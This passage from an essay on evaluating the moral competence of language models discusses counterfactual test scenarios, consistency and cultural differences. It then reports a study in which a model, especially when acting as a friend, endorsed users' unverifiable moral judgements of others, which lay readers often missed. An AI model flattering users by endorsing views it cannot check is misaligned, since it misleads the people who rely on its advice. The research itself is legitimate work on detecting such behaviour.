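A model may also give good advice by reproducing the form of moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas and colleagues describe this as the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They call for new questions that a model can't answer by repeating familiar material or guessing what the user wants to hear. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, interviewed one co-author, the philosopher Joshua May.

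Haas and colleagues also want to know whether models can tell morally relevant details from irrelevant ones. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. They propose writing scenarios in which researchers can swap details of both kinds.

Response A, for instance, advises the nurse to report the error at once because her colleague may be giving out drugs again tonight. In a second version of the scenario, the colleague has gone home and won't be back for a week. If the model still gives the same reason for reporting at once, it has failed to account for a fact that its argument depends on. If it gives a new reason for the same urgency, its advice may not have depended much on the original one. A third version adds only an irrelevant detail, that the ward has blue curtains, so the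 advice should stay the same.

Experts can say beforehand which changes to a dilemma should affect the advice and in what direction. They can agree on this more easily than on the right answer to the original dilemma. For example, supporters of Response A and supporters of Response B could both accept that the report is less urgent if the colleague has gone home.

Few researchers have looked at whether the reasons a model gives are really behind its verdict. Of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey, all but one tested models' verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of their reasoning, but none tested this. In *Discerning What Matters*, which Kilov and Lazar also co-wrote, judges compared how well models spotted and weighed relevant features. But a model may list the right features without having based its recommendation on them.

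Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop looking for a single right answer and ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. A panel can judge the verdicts and reasons from single responses. To judge consistency, the experts need to see the same model's responses to several related cases side by side.

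Consistency is a particular problem for models because they can argue from many moral perspectives. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they may switch between incompatible perspectives and have no stable one of their own. One nurse might get Response A and another in the same position Response B, only because they asked at different times.

### How much understanding an adviser needs

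One objection is that advice is good or bad regardless of how the adviser arrived at it. Human experts also give reasons they thought of after reaching their conclusions, and people still consult them. If the nurse follows good advice, the patient is safe whether or not the model understood anything.

Haas and colleagues reply that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep giving good advice on a large scale. This seems right for new cases, where a model can't rely on familiar answers. But this argument supports only a modest kind of competence, in which the advice changes when the relevant facts do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a stronger sense, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack competence in that sense. A panel can't test for concern by reading advice, and the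 nurse doesn't need the model to have it in order to decide what to do tonight.

May doubts that current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. UAB Reporter notes that it is critical to find out whether a model is morally competent before relying on it to decide, for example, how to allocate organ transplants. The case for demanding more than good-looking answers is stronger in such uses, because someone may act on the model's advice before anyone reviews it.

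Comparing models with people may not be the best way to measure competence, either. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes checking structural conditions, such as whether a model's values are coherent, before deciding which values it should have. Such a test could show that a model contradicts itself, but a model with consistently terrible values might pass. Experts would still have to judge the advice.

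Haas and colleagues also point out that moral norms differ between cultures, while companies sell the same models around the world. Better questions can't solve this problem. A panel of British nurses can't say whether Response B would be acceptable in a hospital in Lagos or Osaka. The researchers suggest that developing tests for different cultures may require a shared global effort.

### What experts notice and users miss

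Many users would run none of these checks and would simply act on a response they found helpful. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, May 2026, revised September) examined what such users might overlook. In the study, GPT-5.6, since replaced, responded to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

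The researchers measured how much each response soothed the user, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the user's view of it, including their moral judgements of other people. If the nurse writes that her manager is a bully who will enjoy sacking her colleague, "That sounds frightening" soothes her, while "She sounds vindictive" endorses a judgement that the model cannot check.

GPT-5.6 was more soothing when told to act as a friend or a therapist than when given no instructions. Compared with that baseline, it endorsed users' views more as a friend and less as a therapist. Ninety-four lay people who read a sample of the responses saw little difference in quality. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's helpfulness 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78.

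Two people with clinical training had separately marked which responses contained each behaviour. They agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and the lay majority spotted 18 of them (60%). Where both experts had found no endorsement, lay people also found none 86% of the time. A study that asked only users which response was more helpful would therefore have missed a real difference in the model's behaviour.

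However, the experts weren't very reliable on endorsement either, with a weighted kappa of only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The 60% figure covers only the instances on which they agreed, which were probably the clearest. With 30 instances, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The average lay rating also agreed with the average expert rating about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.41 against 0.40), although averaging favors the lay raters in that comparison.

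Lay people also missed a third of the cases in which a response offered another way to see the situation, so they may have trouble spotting other kinds of behaviour besides flattery. They were reading about strangers, and a user who is angry with her own manager might be even less likely to notice that the model has taken her side.

Endorsing the user's view is sometimes right, because sometimes the manager really is a bully. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this, but they measured only whether a response endorsed the user's view. An ethics panel would also have to judge whether the endorsement was justified, and often it couldn't do so without hearing the manager's side.
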